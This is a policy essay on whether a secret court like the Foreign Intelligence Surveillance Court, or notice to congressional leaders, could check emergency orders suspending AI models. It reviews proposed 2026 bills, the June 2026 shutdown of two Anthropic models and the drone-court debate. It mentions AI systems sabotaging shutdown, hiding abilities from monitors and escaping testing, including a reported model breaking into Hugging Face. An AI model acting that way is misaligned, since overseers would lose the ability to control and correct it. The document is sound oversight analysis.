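# Prior approval by a secret court or notice to legislators: the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court as a model for checking secret AI emergency action

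## The two checks on secret government action

The United States has two main ways of checking what its government does in secret. The FBI normally needs an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to wiretap a suspected foreign spy inside the country. The court's federal judges hear the government's requests behind closed doors. When the president wants the CIA to influence events in another country while hiding the American role, the president signs a finding, a written determination that the action is necessary, and informs certain members of Congress. No judge takes part, and the members have no power to stop the action.

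Both procedures are obvious models for an emergency in which officials believe an AI system is about to cause serious harm and want to act against it before anyone outside the government knows. Congress did not design either procedure with AI in mind.

### Why Congress created a secret court

From the 1940s to the early 1970s, presidents and attorneys general approved national security wiretaps on their own authority. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that practice for domestic groups in *United States v. United States District Court* (1972), known as the Keith case after the trial judge. Prosecutors had charged a man named Plamondon with bombing a CIA office in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Federal agents had overheard him on wiretaps that Attorney General John Mitchell had approved without a judge. The government argued that the president's duty to protect the nation made this lawful, but no justice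 accepted the argument. The Court held that under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, the officials investigating a threat cannot alone decide when to listen in.

The government had also objected on practical grounds that judges lacked the knowledge to assess security threats, and that every clerk and stenographer who learned of a wiretap might leak it. Justice Lewis Powell, who wrote the opinion, answered that courts regularly deal with difficult subjects, and that if senior officials cannot explain a threat to a judge, one may doubt whether they have good grounds for the wiretap. On leaks, he noted that judges already handled wiretap requests in espionage and sabotage cases. Powell also rejected the government's fallback proposal, a limited court review after the wiretap, partly because it would never reach wiretaps that led to no prosecution.

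In a separate opinion, Justice William Douglas cited Senator Edward Kennedy's figures on how long surveillance lasted. Devices that agents installed without a warrant ran for an average of 78 to 209 days, compared with 13 days for devices under a court order. Intelligence wiretaps tend to run longer than criminal ones under any procedure, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of requiring a judge's approval. But the figures give some idea of how long surveillance lasted when nobody outside the executive branch had to approve it.

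The ruling left a large gap because the U.S. Supreme Court expressed no view on surveillance of foreign powers and their agents. For sensitive domestic cases, the Court suggested that Congress might direct surveillance requests to a specially designated court.

Congress took up the idea after a series of scandals. In January 1975 the Senate set up a committee under Senator Frank Church to investigate the intelligence agencies. The U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities* describes its findings. The National Security Agency had monitored wire communications to and from the United States under two projects code-named SHAMROCK and MINARET. The FBI had run a long program, COINTELPRO, to disrupt and discredit groups it considered a threat to the social order. Its targets included Martin Luther King Jr. The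 committee concluded in 1976 that the agencies had undermined citizens' constitutional rights, mainly because nobody had applied the ordinary checks and balances to them.

Both checks resulted partly from that inquiry. In 1976 the Senate created a permanent intelligence committee, one of the two committees that now receive notice of covert action. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which set up the surveillance court.

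### The court and its judges

The chief justice of the United States chooses the court's 11 judges from the federal trial judges. Under the U.S. Code, they must come from at least seven regional federal circuits, and at least three must live within 20 miles of Washington. Each judge may serve only one term of up to seven years. The terms overlap, so the membership changes gradually. For example, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Current and Past Members* (2026) lists three new judges starting on May 19, 2026, the day Carl Nichols, a trial judge in Washington, became presiding judge.

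The judges travel to Washington in rotation to hear applications, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. Most of the work is ex parte, meaning the judge hears only from the government. The target usually does not know the case exists. In some cases the court appoints an amicus, an outside lawyer or expert, to give it independent arguments or technical advice.

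A judge who rejects an application must immediately write down every reason. The government can then appeal to the Court of Review, a panel of three judges whom the chief justice also chooses, and then to the Supreme Court. It cannot take the same application to a different judge of the surveillance court. Approvals are rarely reviewed, because the government is the only party and has won, although the surveillance court can itself refer a question of law to the Court of Review. The Court of Review had no case to hear until 2002.

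For most of this history, outsiders could see very little. *The Evolution and Jurisprudence of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* (Donohue, 2021) reports more than 14,000 orders but only one public opinion between 1978 and 2001. Since 2015, the law has required yearly public figures on applications, denials and amicus appointments. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts publishes them in its *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*.

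The court can approve only what Congress has authorized it to approve. In 1981, as Donohue recounts, the Justice Department asked it to approve a physical search but also submitted a memorandum arguing that the court had no power to do so. The court agreed and declined to approve the search. The executive branch kept conducting such searches on its own claimed authority until Congress extended FISA to cover them in the 1990s.

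Under Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008 to cover collecting the communications of foreigners abroad, the court approves yearly rules for the whole program and does not rule on individual targets. Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, and three days later Viviani (2026), in *Trump won't back FISA renewal unless Save America Act passed too*, reported that the president was attaching a new condition to its renewal. The model for prior approval is the court's older procedure, in which the government asks a judge for permission to watch one target.

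### An ordinary application

Suppose the FBI suspects an engineer in Chicago, an American citizen, of working for a foreign intelligence service and wants to tap the engineer's phone. An officer writes an application under oath. According to the U.S. Code, it must identify the target and give the facts behind the officer's belief that the engineer is an agent of a foreign power and that such an agent is using the phone or is about to. The officer also describes the information the FBI wants, how the tap will work, how long it should last, and any earlier applications involving the same person or phone. The application must also include minimization procedures, which limit what the government may collect, keep and share about Americans.

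In 2024 Congress added several accuracy requirements. The officer must now swear to the statement of facts and include any known information that might count against the government's case. The officer must also certify that a government lawyer has heard about anything that might reasonably call the application into question.

Next, a senior official certifies that the information is foreign intelligence, that obtaining it is a significant purpose of the wiretap, and that normal investigative methods could not reasonably obtain it. This official can be the president's national security adviser or someone such as the secretary of defense or the director of the CIA or the FBI. The attorney general must then approve the application before it goes to the court.

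The U.S. Code's *Issuance of order* sets out the judge's task. The central test is probable cause, a reasonable basis for belief that falls well short of proof. From the facts in the application, the judge must find probable cause to believe both that the engineer is an agent of a foreign power and that such an agent is using the phone. The judge cannot treat an American as a foreign agent solely because of activities the First Amendment protects, such as political speech. The judge also checks that the minimization procedures meet the legal definition and that the application is complete.

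The judge has much less room to question the senior official's certification. If the target is an American, the judge asks only whether the certification is clearly wrong. If the target is a foreigner, the judge checks only that the certification is there.

A judge who finds that an application meets these conditions must grant it, though the judge can first demand more information and can modify the order. The judge cannot refuse because the wiretap seems unwise or because its discovery would damage relations with another country. That limit makes sense for wiretaps, where disputes are usually about facts. It is less obviously suited to a decision such as shutting down an AI system that hospitals or banks rely on, where officials may agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the danger justifies the disruption.

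A surveillance order against an American lasts at most 90 days. An order against a foreign power can last a year. Since 2024, so can an order against a foreign power's agent who is not a "US person", a category that covers citizens and permanent residents. The limit for those agents had been 120 days. To continue the surveillance, the government must apply again, and for American targets the same judge should normally decide. The judge may also check whether the government followed the minimization procedures. In an emergency, the attorney general can start the surveillance first and apply to the court within seven days.

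### The president's finding and notice to Congress

Covert action is subject to different rules, set out in section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*. Congress enacted them in their present form in 1991 and tightened them in 2010. A covert action is an activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while keeping the U.S. government's role hidden. The definition excludes ordinary intelligence gathering and traditional diplomatic, military and law enforcement activities. The government may not use covert action to influence politics or public opinion in the United States.

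Before agencies may spend money on a covert action, the president must issue a finding that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. Nobody outside the executive branch tests the president's judgment against evidence. By law, the finding must name each agency that will fund the action or take a significant part in it. It cannot authorize anything that would violate the Constitution or a statute, and apart from the allowance for urgent cases, it cannot approve something that has already happened.

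The finding should be in writing. If the president must act immediately and has no time to write one, someone must record the decision in writing as it is made, and the president then has at most 48 hours to turn that record into a formal finding. The 48-hour limit applies to writing the finding, not to telling Congress.

By default, the president must report a covert action finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees as soon as possible after approving it and before the action starts (Congressional Research Service, 2019).

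The president may depart from the default in two ways, one concerning who receives the report and the other concerning timing. In extraordinary circumstances affecting vital national interests, the president may limit the report to the Gang of Eight, made up of the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior member from each party on the two intelligence committees. These eight should still be told before the action begins. The president must give written reasons for the restriction, tell the other committee members that the report exists, and describe it to them in general terms. Within 180 days, the president must either give both full committees access to the finding or state again why that is impossible.

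The other departure is notice after the fact. A president who has told neither the committees nor the Gang of Eight in advance must fully inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why there was no prior notice. The U.S. Code doesn't set a number of days, so a president who wants to delay has a good deal of room, and the main burden is having to give a written reason.

Whether notice comes early or late, the U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* state explicitly that the rules do not require the committees' approval before an intelligence activity starts. Members who dislike what they hear can object, ask for documents or try to persuade Congress to deny funding. An objection may well change a president's mind, but it has no legal force.

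| | Surveillance court | Covert action |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A federal judge, on an application that the attorney general has approved | The president |
| When | Before surveillance starts, except in emergencies | The president decides before the action starts; Congress normally hears before it starts too, but sometimes later |
| On what test | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and that such a power or agent is using the phone or place | The president's own finding that the action is necessary for foreign policy objectives and important to national security |
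| Who can say no | The attorney general, then the judge | Nobody outside the executive branch, unless Congress denies the money |
| What follows a refusal | The surveillance may not go ahead; the judge gives written reasons and the government may appeal | If legislators object, the president may go ahead anyway |

The two checks overlap slightly. Since 2024, the Gang of Eight and the senior members of the two Judiciary Committees have had the right to attend the surveillance court's proceedings, though the judge still makes the decision.

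An AI emergency order, by which the government would suspend, restrict or shut down an AI model because of an urgent danger, does not fit either procedure. It is not surveillance, and stopping an American company's model that runs in Virginia is hardly an attempt to influence conditions abroad. Congress would have to decide which procedure to copy, a judge's permission or notice to legislators. For secret action against a dangerous AI system, the two can be compared on speed, independence, accuracy and consequences. A judge's approval is little use if it takes a week and the harm is expected that evening. Whoever does the checking must be free to disagree with the officials who want the order. They also need accurate facts, because even an independent judge can approve a bad order on false ones. The check must also have consequences when the answer is no or when officials turn out to have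 misled the people checking them.

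## The AI emergency powers proposed in 2026 and the checks attached to them

Members of Congress proposed several AI emergency powers in the second half of 2026, after the government pushed two AI models offline in June without any law designed for the purpose. The proposals differ in who may order a company to suspend a model, what that official must find first, and how soon a judge can examine the order. By early December, Congress had passed none of them.

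### The June 2026 dispute over Fable and Mythos

Anthropic, an American AI company, makes the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, Amazon warned US officials that a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safety limits, could give people access to Fable's hacking abilities. The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models and imposed strict export controls. Anthropic withdrew them from all users. Axios based its account of the warning and the deadline on unnamed people familiar with the events.

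The office of Rep. Lieu, a sponsor of one of the later bills, identified the Commerce Department as the agency that acted and called its use of an export law awkward. Export laws are meant to keep sensitive goods and technology out of foreign hands, but in this case American customers lost the models too.

Few people seem to have known beforehand. Amazon took its warning to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was already following the launch of Mythos because large American banks planned to use it. Axios doesn't mention a judge, notice to Congress, or anyone outside the executive branch checking Amazon's warning before the 90 minutes ran out. Officials may still have told some legislators, but on the available account, the government used neither the court approval that applies to wiretaps nor the notice to Congress that applies to covert action.

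Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that the process felt "very ad hoc". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a technology policy center at Georgetown University, wanted a government agency with enough technical skill to examine what companies are building. She suggested assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, because companies face commercial pressure to rush any test required before a release. Such an agency could also help in an emergency, since it would already know something about the model and depend less on a warning from another company.

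### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a dedicated shutdown power in July in H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

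The bill applies to companies that sell access to very large AI systems. The computing power used to develop the system must have cost more than $100 million at market prices, and the company must have earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year. These companies would have to maintain the technical means to cut off users or shut the system down.

The homeland security secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Several kinds of event qualify, provided they happen outside structured testing:

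- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

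Because the incident must already have occurred, the power may not cover an emergency that officials see coming. A newly discovered jailbreak is not on the list, even if officials expect somebody to use it that evening. The Office of Rep. Lieu presented the bill as a response to the June dispute and to an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is doubtful that the power covers either, because the known problem in June was a weakness in a model's safeguards and the Hugging Face break-in began during a test. The government could argue that the test stopped being "structured" once the model escaped, but a company could dispute that.

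Before ordering anything, the secretary must consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, neither of whom can veto the order. The required action must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, so it could be as narrow as suspending one account or as broad as shutting down the whole system. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no end date for an order. A company that disobeys could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

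Upon issuing an order, the secretary must send Congress a report on the incident that names the company and explains the determination and the action ordered. The bill sets no deadline for the report, so a secretary could delay it, much as a president can exploit the vague timing rule for late notice of covert action.

The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary has five days to answer. If the secretary doesn't answer in time, the request fails automatically. The order stays in force throughout. The company can also petition the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill doesn't require the company to wait for the secretary's answer, so it could go to court on the first day. The bill doesn't specify how quickly the judges must rule or how much they should defer to the secretary. Federal appeals courts can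 ordinarily suspend an agency's order while they consider a challenge, and the bill doesn't remove that power.

An order under this bill would be hard to keep secret, because the company must tell the system's users and operators, as far as practicable, that the order exists and how it may affect them.

### The FRONTIER Act

A longer bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The House referred it to committee on July 23, 2026, with three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Most of the bill concerns safety plans, audits and incident reports, but Section 8 of the July text gives the secretary of commerce an emergency power to suspend or restrict an AI model.

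The secretary can use this power before any harm has occurred, but must first find an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a frontier model, which the bill defines as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute to the incident in one of several ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. An order can cover a model's development and internal use as well as its public release.

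The bill defines "imminent" more loosely than the word suggests. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of such harm, and an imminent one is a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Read literally, the risk has to exist now, but the harm could be years away. A court might well read the word more strictly because the section is about emergencies.

#### Provisional and final orders

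The secretary starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination of the risk and no technical assessment. The company normally gets notice first and a chance to fix the problem and be heard. The secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent, but must explain why in writing. The order takes effect as soon as the company receives it.

The company then has 10 days to apply for a hearing. The secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of receiving the application. The secretary may choose an officer to run the hearing, so the review is not independent. Still, the company would have rights that the target of a surveillance order lacks. It would know about the case and see all the information the secretary relied on, and the secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. The bill makes no express exception for classified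 information, which could be a problem if the main evidence is an intercepted message.

The secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order is in effect, and must make a full written finding that includes the facts behind it. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time.

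#### How long a company could wait for a court

No court may review or suspend a provisional order before the secretary issues a final one, except on a claim that section 8 itself, or the secretary's structure or authority under the act, violates the Constitution. A company whose only objection is that officials have misunderstood its model has to wait for the final order.

Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on March 1. The company has until March 11 to apply for a hearing. If it applies on the last day, the secretary has until April 10 to decide. The order could then continue for another seven days, to April 17, but a provisional order cannot last more than 45 days, so it ends on April 15 at the latest. If the secretary has not issued a final order by then, which the company could challenge, the suspension ends.

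The company may therefore have to wait up to 45 days before it can go to court on non-constitutional grounds. It can shorten the wait by applying immediately. If it applies on March 1 and the secretary meets the 30-day deadline, the provisional order ends by April 7, after 37 days. By comparison, the attorney general must apply to the surveillance court within seven days of starting emergency surveillance.

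A court ruling would take longer still. The company would sue in the federal trial court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days and move as fast as it can but has no deadline for deciding. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. The judge could overturn or suspend a final order only if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Under that test, judges generally ask whether an agency's decision was reasonable rather than make the decision again themselves. A final order issued on April 15 could run until July 14 before the secretary needed to renew it.

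The secretary could also let a provisional order expire without issuing a final one. The company might then never get a ruling on whether the order was justified, because the FRONTIER Act allows review of a provisional order only after a final order exists. The secretary cannot issue another provisional order on the same facts. But 45 days is a long time for a company to lose its main product, and officials who doubted their evidence would have a reason to let the order expire before a judge reviewed it.

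The bill could require a judge to enforce an order that no judge may examine. If a company ignores a provisional order, the attorney general can sue. Once the attorney general shows a violation, the court must order the company to comply. The company could owe up to $10 million for each day of violation, and anyone who willfully violates an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

#### Notice to Congress and other powers

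Within three days of issuing any emergency order, the secretary must send a copy, the reasons for it and any technical assessment to the commerce and judiciary committees of both chambers. The secretary need not notify the intelligence committees. The notice must be unclassified as far as practicable, but may include a classified annex. The four committees cannot block an order, but they also receive notice within seven days when one ends or a court changes it, and a general report at least twice a year.

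The public may learn less, because the secretary has to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions where necessary, but does not have to publish provisional orders. The company may announce that it has received a provisional order, since section 8 does not require it to keep the order secret.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer's work on a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Action outside the section would be unenforceable, and the company could sue immediately. This would rule out a repeat of the June shutdown if officials had acted on that ground. A government that wanted to keep using export law could give another reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival. But the clause covers any action based "in substantial part" on the catastrophic risk, so a judge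 would have to determine the officials' real reasons.

### The proposals from the fall

In September the Senate was working on its own version. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) relayed a Reuters report that negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws.

Anthropic's proposal is the only one that clearly requires the government to go to court before acting, which makes it the closest to the surveillance court's procedure. Politico published the discussion draft on October 16, after the company had been circulating it to legislators. The Next Web reported that month, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent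 catastrophic risk.

Safety advocates disliked the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. The June episode gives that objection some support, since the government got two models taken offline without, as far as anyone has reported, asking a judge. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in requiring court approval first, because the government's action in June had been against Anthropic. Shortly before that dispute, though, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should have the power to block or reverse a release when outside assessments showed unacceptable risks. A court-first rule is compatible with that position, but it gives the government a weaker power than letting an official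 issue the order would.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three more proposals on December 4. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models.

The first is Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. It has no binding federal safety standards. It leaves stronger state laws in place, while the July version would override state laws on several subjects. Obernolte, who led the July version, had not signed on to the revision, although he and Trahan were still talking.

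The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah, and two Democratic backers, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer. They announced an outline on November 19. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs promised a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The announcement also promised due process. Targeted News Service carried the release of the draft text on December 2. According to Hashim and colleagues, the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately after the bill became law, while most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. The government would also place evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them.

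Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require a company to obtain government approval before releasing an advanced model. This differs from the surveillance court's prior approval, which the government itself must seek from a judge. Hashim and colleagues note that the requirement would in effect write the Trump administration's existing practice into law. Approval before release would be of little help if a model became dangerous only afterward, and officials would still need some way to stop it.

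### Which proposals put a court first

The proposals fall into three groups. Under a court-first design, officials must persuade a judge before a suspension starts. Under a court-later design, officials act and the company can sue afterwards. Under a notice-only design, officials tell Congress, and no court can review the order.

| Proposal | Date and status | Who orders the suspension | Type of check |
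|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed in the House, July 2026 | Homeland security secretary | Court later; the company can petition immediately. Congress gets a report with no deadline |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Sent to House committee, July 23, 2026 | Commerce secretary | Notice only for up to 45 days, apart from constitutional claims, then court later |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Under negotiation, September 2026 | Federal government | Unclear |
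| Anthropic's draft | Published by Politico, October 16, 2026; never a bill before Congress | Federal government, after persuading a court | Court first |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Proposed by December 4, 2026 | Federal government, through a Commerce Department regulator | Probably court later |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline November 19, draft text December 2, 2026 | Commerce secretary | Probably court later |
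| MONITOR Act | Announced December 3, 2026 | Federal government, through a Commerce Department regulator | Probably court later |

The last three rows include the word "probably" because, under American law, companies can normally challenge a federal agency's final decision in court unless Congress has ruled that out, and Hashim and colleagues describe no requirement to persuade a judge first. Details like those in section 8 of the July FRONTIER Act would determine how long a company had to wait and what it had to prove.

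No proposal in the table clearly relies on notice alone throughout, but the July FRONTIER Act comes close during the weeks that matter most in an emergency. For up to 45 days, Congress would know about the order but have no power to stop it, and the courts could not intervene unless the company raised certain kinds of constitutional claim.

### Three example cases

Besides ordering a company to suspend a model, officials in an AI emergency might want to inspect a company's computers without warning it, or to disable a system in another country.

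**Case A** is an open order to a company. Officials believe that an American company's model is about to help criminals attack hospital computer networks, so the commerce secretary orders the company to suspend it. The public may not know about the order at first, but the company does, and it can argue back.

**Case B: a secret search of a company's systems.** Officials suspect that someone at an American AI company is hiding evidence that a model has escaped the company's control. They want to enter the company's systems and copy files without telling anyone there, because a warning could give that person time to delete the evidence.

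**Case C: a covert cyber operation abroad.** An AI system in a foreign data center is preparing attacks on American power companies. The president wants to disable it remotely and hide the US role. Serving an order on the system's operators would reveal the operation.

The bills deal almost entirely with case A. The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to case B, since it would allow the homeland security secretary to demand documents, investigate, and inspect a company's premises to confirm that it had obeyed an order, but not to search in secret. The evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would also work inside a company with its knowledge, though their presence might make a secret search less necessary.

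Case C would mostly remain under the covert action statute, though the FRONTIER Act could unintentionally complicate this. The Act defines a frontier developer as any entity that operates in "interstate or foreign commerce" and has trained a large enough model, which might include a foreign company with American customers. If so, the clause that makes section 8 the only permitted route would, read literally, bar the president from secretly disabling that company's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A court would probably hesitate to read the clause that way. The developer would also have to sue to enforce it, and would first need to find out who had attacked its system.

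## Which secret actions a judge can rule on

A judge can usually decide whether the facts support a wiretap on a particular person. Judges have less experience with the broader questions behind a decision to shut down an AI model or disable a foreign data center, and the Constitution may bar them from answering some of those questions.

### Why wiretaps suit a judge

The surveillance court's work resembles approving an ordinary search warrant. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review compared the two in *In re Sealed Case* (2002), the first appeal from the surveillance court. A criminal warrant requires a neutral judge, probable cause, and a specific description of the place to search and the things to look for. Under the criminal wiretap law, the judge needs probable cause that someone is committing, has committed or is about to commit a listed crime. Under FISA, the judge looks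 for links to a foreign power instead, but for Americans the definition of a foreign agent depends largely on criminal conduct such as sabotage, so the two tests overlap. The Court of Review did not decide whether a FISA order is a warrant in the constitutional sense, but thought it came close.

The application for the Chicago engineer might state that the engineer met a known foreign intelligence officer four times and copied files before each meeting. A judge needs no special knowledge of espionage to decide whether those facts amount to probable cause that the engineer works for the officer's government. Under the U.S. Code, the order must identify or describe the target, the phones or places if known, and the type of information the government wants. Officials therefore know what they may do, and a judge can later tell whether they did something else.

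The 2002 appeal arose because the surveillance court did more than approve a wiretap. It also ordered the Justice Department to keep prosecutors from directing intelligence surveillance and to invite lawyers from a particular office to certain meetings between prosecutors and the FBI. The Court of Review reversed those conditions. It found no basis for them in FISA and thought the surveillance court might have exceeded the constitutional limits on federal judges by managing a department's staff. A judge who tried to supervise how officials contain a dangerous AI model could face the same objection.

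### The proposal for a drone court

In 2013 politicians and lawyers debated whether a judge should approve drone killings in advance. An American drone had killed Anwar al-Awlaki in Yemen in 2011. He was a US citizen whom the government accused of planning attacks for al-Qaeda. After a Justice Department paper defending such killings leaked in early 2013, Senator Dianne Feinstein, former defense secretary Robert Gates and the *New York Times* supported creating a court to approve targets, modeled on the surveillance court, according to Nextgov's *Why a Secret Court Won't Solve the Drone-Strike Problem* (2013). Congress never created the court.

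Supporters of a drone court mainly objected to officials deciding alone and in secret whom to kill. The Nation's *What's Wrong With Obama's Drone Policy* acknowledged doubts about a secret, one-sided process, but answered that warrants had worked well for centuries by putting an independent person between the government and the citizen. In *Jeh Johnson Speech on "A 'Drone Court'"*, Johnson (2013), the Pentagon's former general counsel, agreed that judges with life tenure would add credibility and rigor, and might set an example for other countries that acquired armed drones. He remained skeptical because he thought the court would face serious constitutional and practical problems.

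#### No case to decide

Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", which normally means disputes between opposing sides. Federal judges may not act as the president's legal advisers. The proposed drone court would hear only from the government, without the target's knowledge. In *Why a "Drone Court" Won't Work* (2013), the law professor Stephen Vladeck considered the lack of an opponent the proposal's deepest legal flaw.

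The surveillance court usually hears only one side too. Laurence Silberman raised that objection to FISA in 1978, when Congress was considering the law. In 2002 the Court of Review, with Silberman as one of its three judges, dismissed the objection in a footnote.

Vladeck explained why the surveillance court survives the objection and a drone court might not. Courts have accepted one-sided surveillance hearings because they resemble applications for search warrants, and a person searched by the police can usually challenge the warrant later, by asking a criminal court to exclude the evidence or by suing. FISA also allows damages suits. Vladeck called this reasoning a fiction, because it is a stretch to treat intelligence wiretaps as preparation for a later court case. But even this reasoning would not be available for a drone court, because the court's purpose would be to make later review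 unnecessary.

Two other law professors, Amos Guiora and Jeffrey Brand, proposed solving the problem by giving the target a lawyer with a security clearance. Vladeck replied in Just Security's *Drone Courts* that adding this lawyer might not create a real dispute. The lawyer could hardly consult the target without revealing the planned strike, so they would be more of a public advocate than anyone's representative.

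#### The president's powers

The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, and Johnson argued that Congress cannot transfer part of that role to judges. Vladeck was less sympathetic to presidential war powers in general, but thought that if the president has any that Congress can't remove, they include some freedom to defend the country against attack.

An exception for emergencies would reduce the conflict. Opinio Juris' *These Aren't the Courts We're Looking For* (2013) notes that the *New York Times* included one in its proposal. Vladeck expected such an exception to cover almost every strike, because the chance to strike is often brief.

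#### Imminence and expertise

In 2012 Attorney General Eric Holder set out conditions for killing an American abroad. The target had to be a senior al-Qaeda leader who was actively planning to kill Americans, and had to pose an imminent threat. Capture had to be infeasible, and the operation had to follow the laws of war. Johnson thought a judge could plausibly decide only whether the target was such a leader. He had seen the feasibility of a capture change several times in one night, and he wanted officials to keep reassessing it until the last minute. If every reassessment had to go to a judge, they might reassess less often.

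Vladeck's testimony to a House committee, *Drones and the War on Terror* (2013), made a similar distinction between whether someone belongs to an enemy group and whether a threat is imminent. Federal judges had already used highly classified evidence to decide whether particular prisoners at Guantánamo belonged to al-Qaeda or an allied group, so secrecy and an unfamiliar subject don't put a question beyond a judge's ability. Imminence is harder to judge beforehand. Vladeck compared it to making police officers get a judge's permission before shooting in self-defense, when the legality of the shooting depends on what is happening at that moment.

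Neal Katyal, a former acting solicitor general, was more doubtful about judges. In a *New York Times* article that Reason's *To Check the President's Power of Life and Death* quotes, he argued that federal judges lack national security expertise and aren't used to ruling on "lightning-fast timetables". Jack Goldsmith, a former Justice Department official, answered in *Neal Katyal on a Drone “National Security Court” Within the Executive Branch* (2013) that judges often act very quickly in surveillance cases. He added that most of the proposals concerned putting people on target lists, which can take officials weeks or months.

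How much time a judge has depends partly on what "imminent" means. If it means an attack is hours away, the judge may have no time to examine the evidence. The leaked Justice Department paper used a much looser meaning, under which a leader continually planning attacks could count as an imminent threat. That meaning leaves time for a hearing, but makes the condition so easy to meet that the judge would have little to enforce. The July FRONTIER Act's loose definition creates the same difficulty for AI.

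#### What a judge's signature would do

Vladeck feared that a drone court would make unlawful killings more likely to look lawful. Even a judge with doubts would feel strong pressure to approve a strike, because wrongly refusing one might make the judge partly responsible for many deaths. The judge would also see only the government's evidence, so strikes that a court might have condemned afterward, with fuller facts, would carry a judge's approval. Johnson imagined judges complaining that it is not their job to provide "top cover" for officials.

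Katyal also worried about refusals. In a passage reprinted in The Weaker Party's *From the NYT* (2013), he wrote that a president could too easily blame a judge for a failure to act. These fears are plausible but untested, because no drone court ever sat. They are also weaker for an AI emergency order, because a judge can lift a wrongly approved suspension the next day but can't undo a killing. Customers may still have suffered in the meantime.

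### Review afterward or inside the executive branch

Vladeck instead proposed letting targets or their families sue for one dollar after a strike. The small sum would keep the suits focused on whether the government had acted lawfully. Lawyers with security clearances would represent the families, as they already did for Guantánamo prisoners, and judges would have time to consider what officials had known. A ruling against the government would also be a warning to officials considering a similar strike.

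Congress would have had to pass a law for this to work, because victims had no clear right to sue, the government could withhold evidence as a state secret, and officials had legal immunity. Vladeck thought Congress could remove these obstacles, except perhaps the president's own immunity. He accepted that no verdict could fully compensate for a death and that much of the litigation would be secret.

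Congress did not pass such a law, and a later case showed how little families could achieve without one. Relatives of Yemenis killed by a drone strike argued that no emergency had justified it. The trial court dismissed the suit because it raised a "political question" for the executive branch, according to Marjorie Cohn, a law professor. The appeals court agreed in *Ahmed Salem Bin Ali Jaber v. United States* (2017). Judge Janice Rogers Brown wrote separately that this doctrine prevented American courts from effectively supervising drone warfare.

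Katyal preferred a tribunal inside the executive branch. Expert lawyers would argue for each side and change sides every few years, so that they understood both. The president's most senior national security advisers would decide, in writing if possible, and the congressional intelligence committees would later receive the decisions. The president could overrule the tribunal but would have to explain why to Congress.

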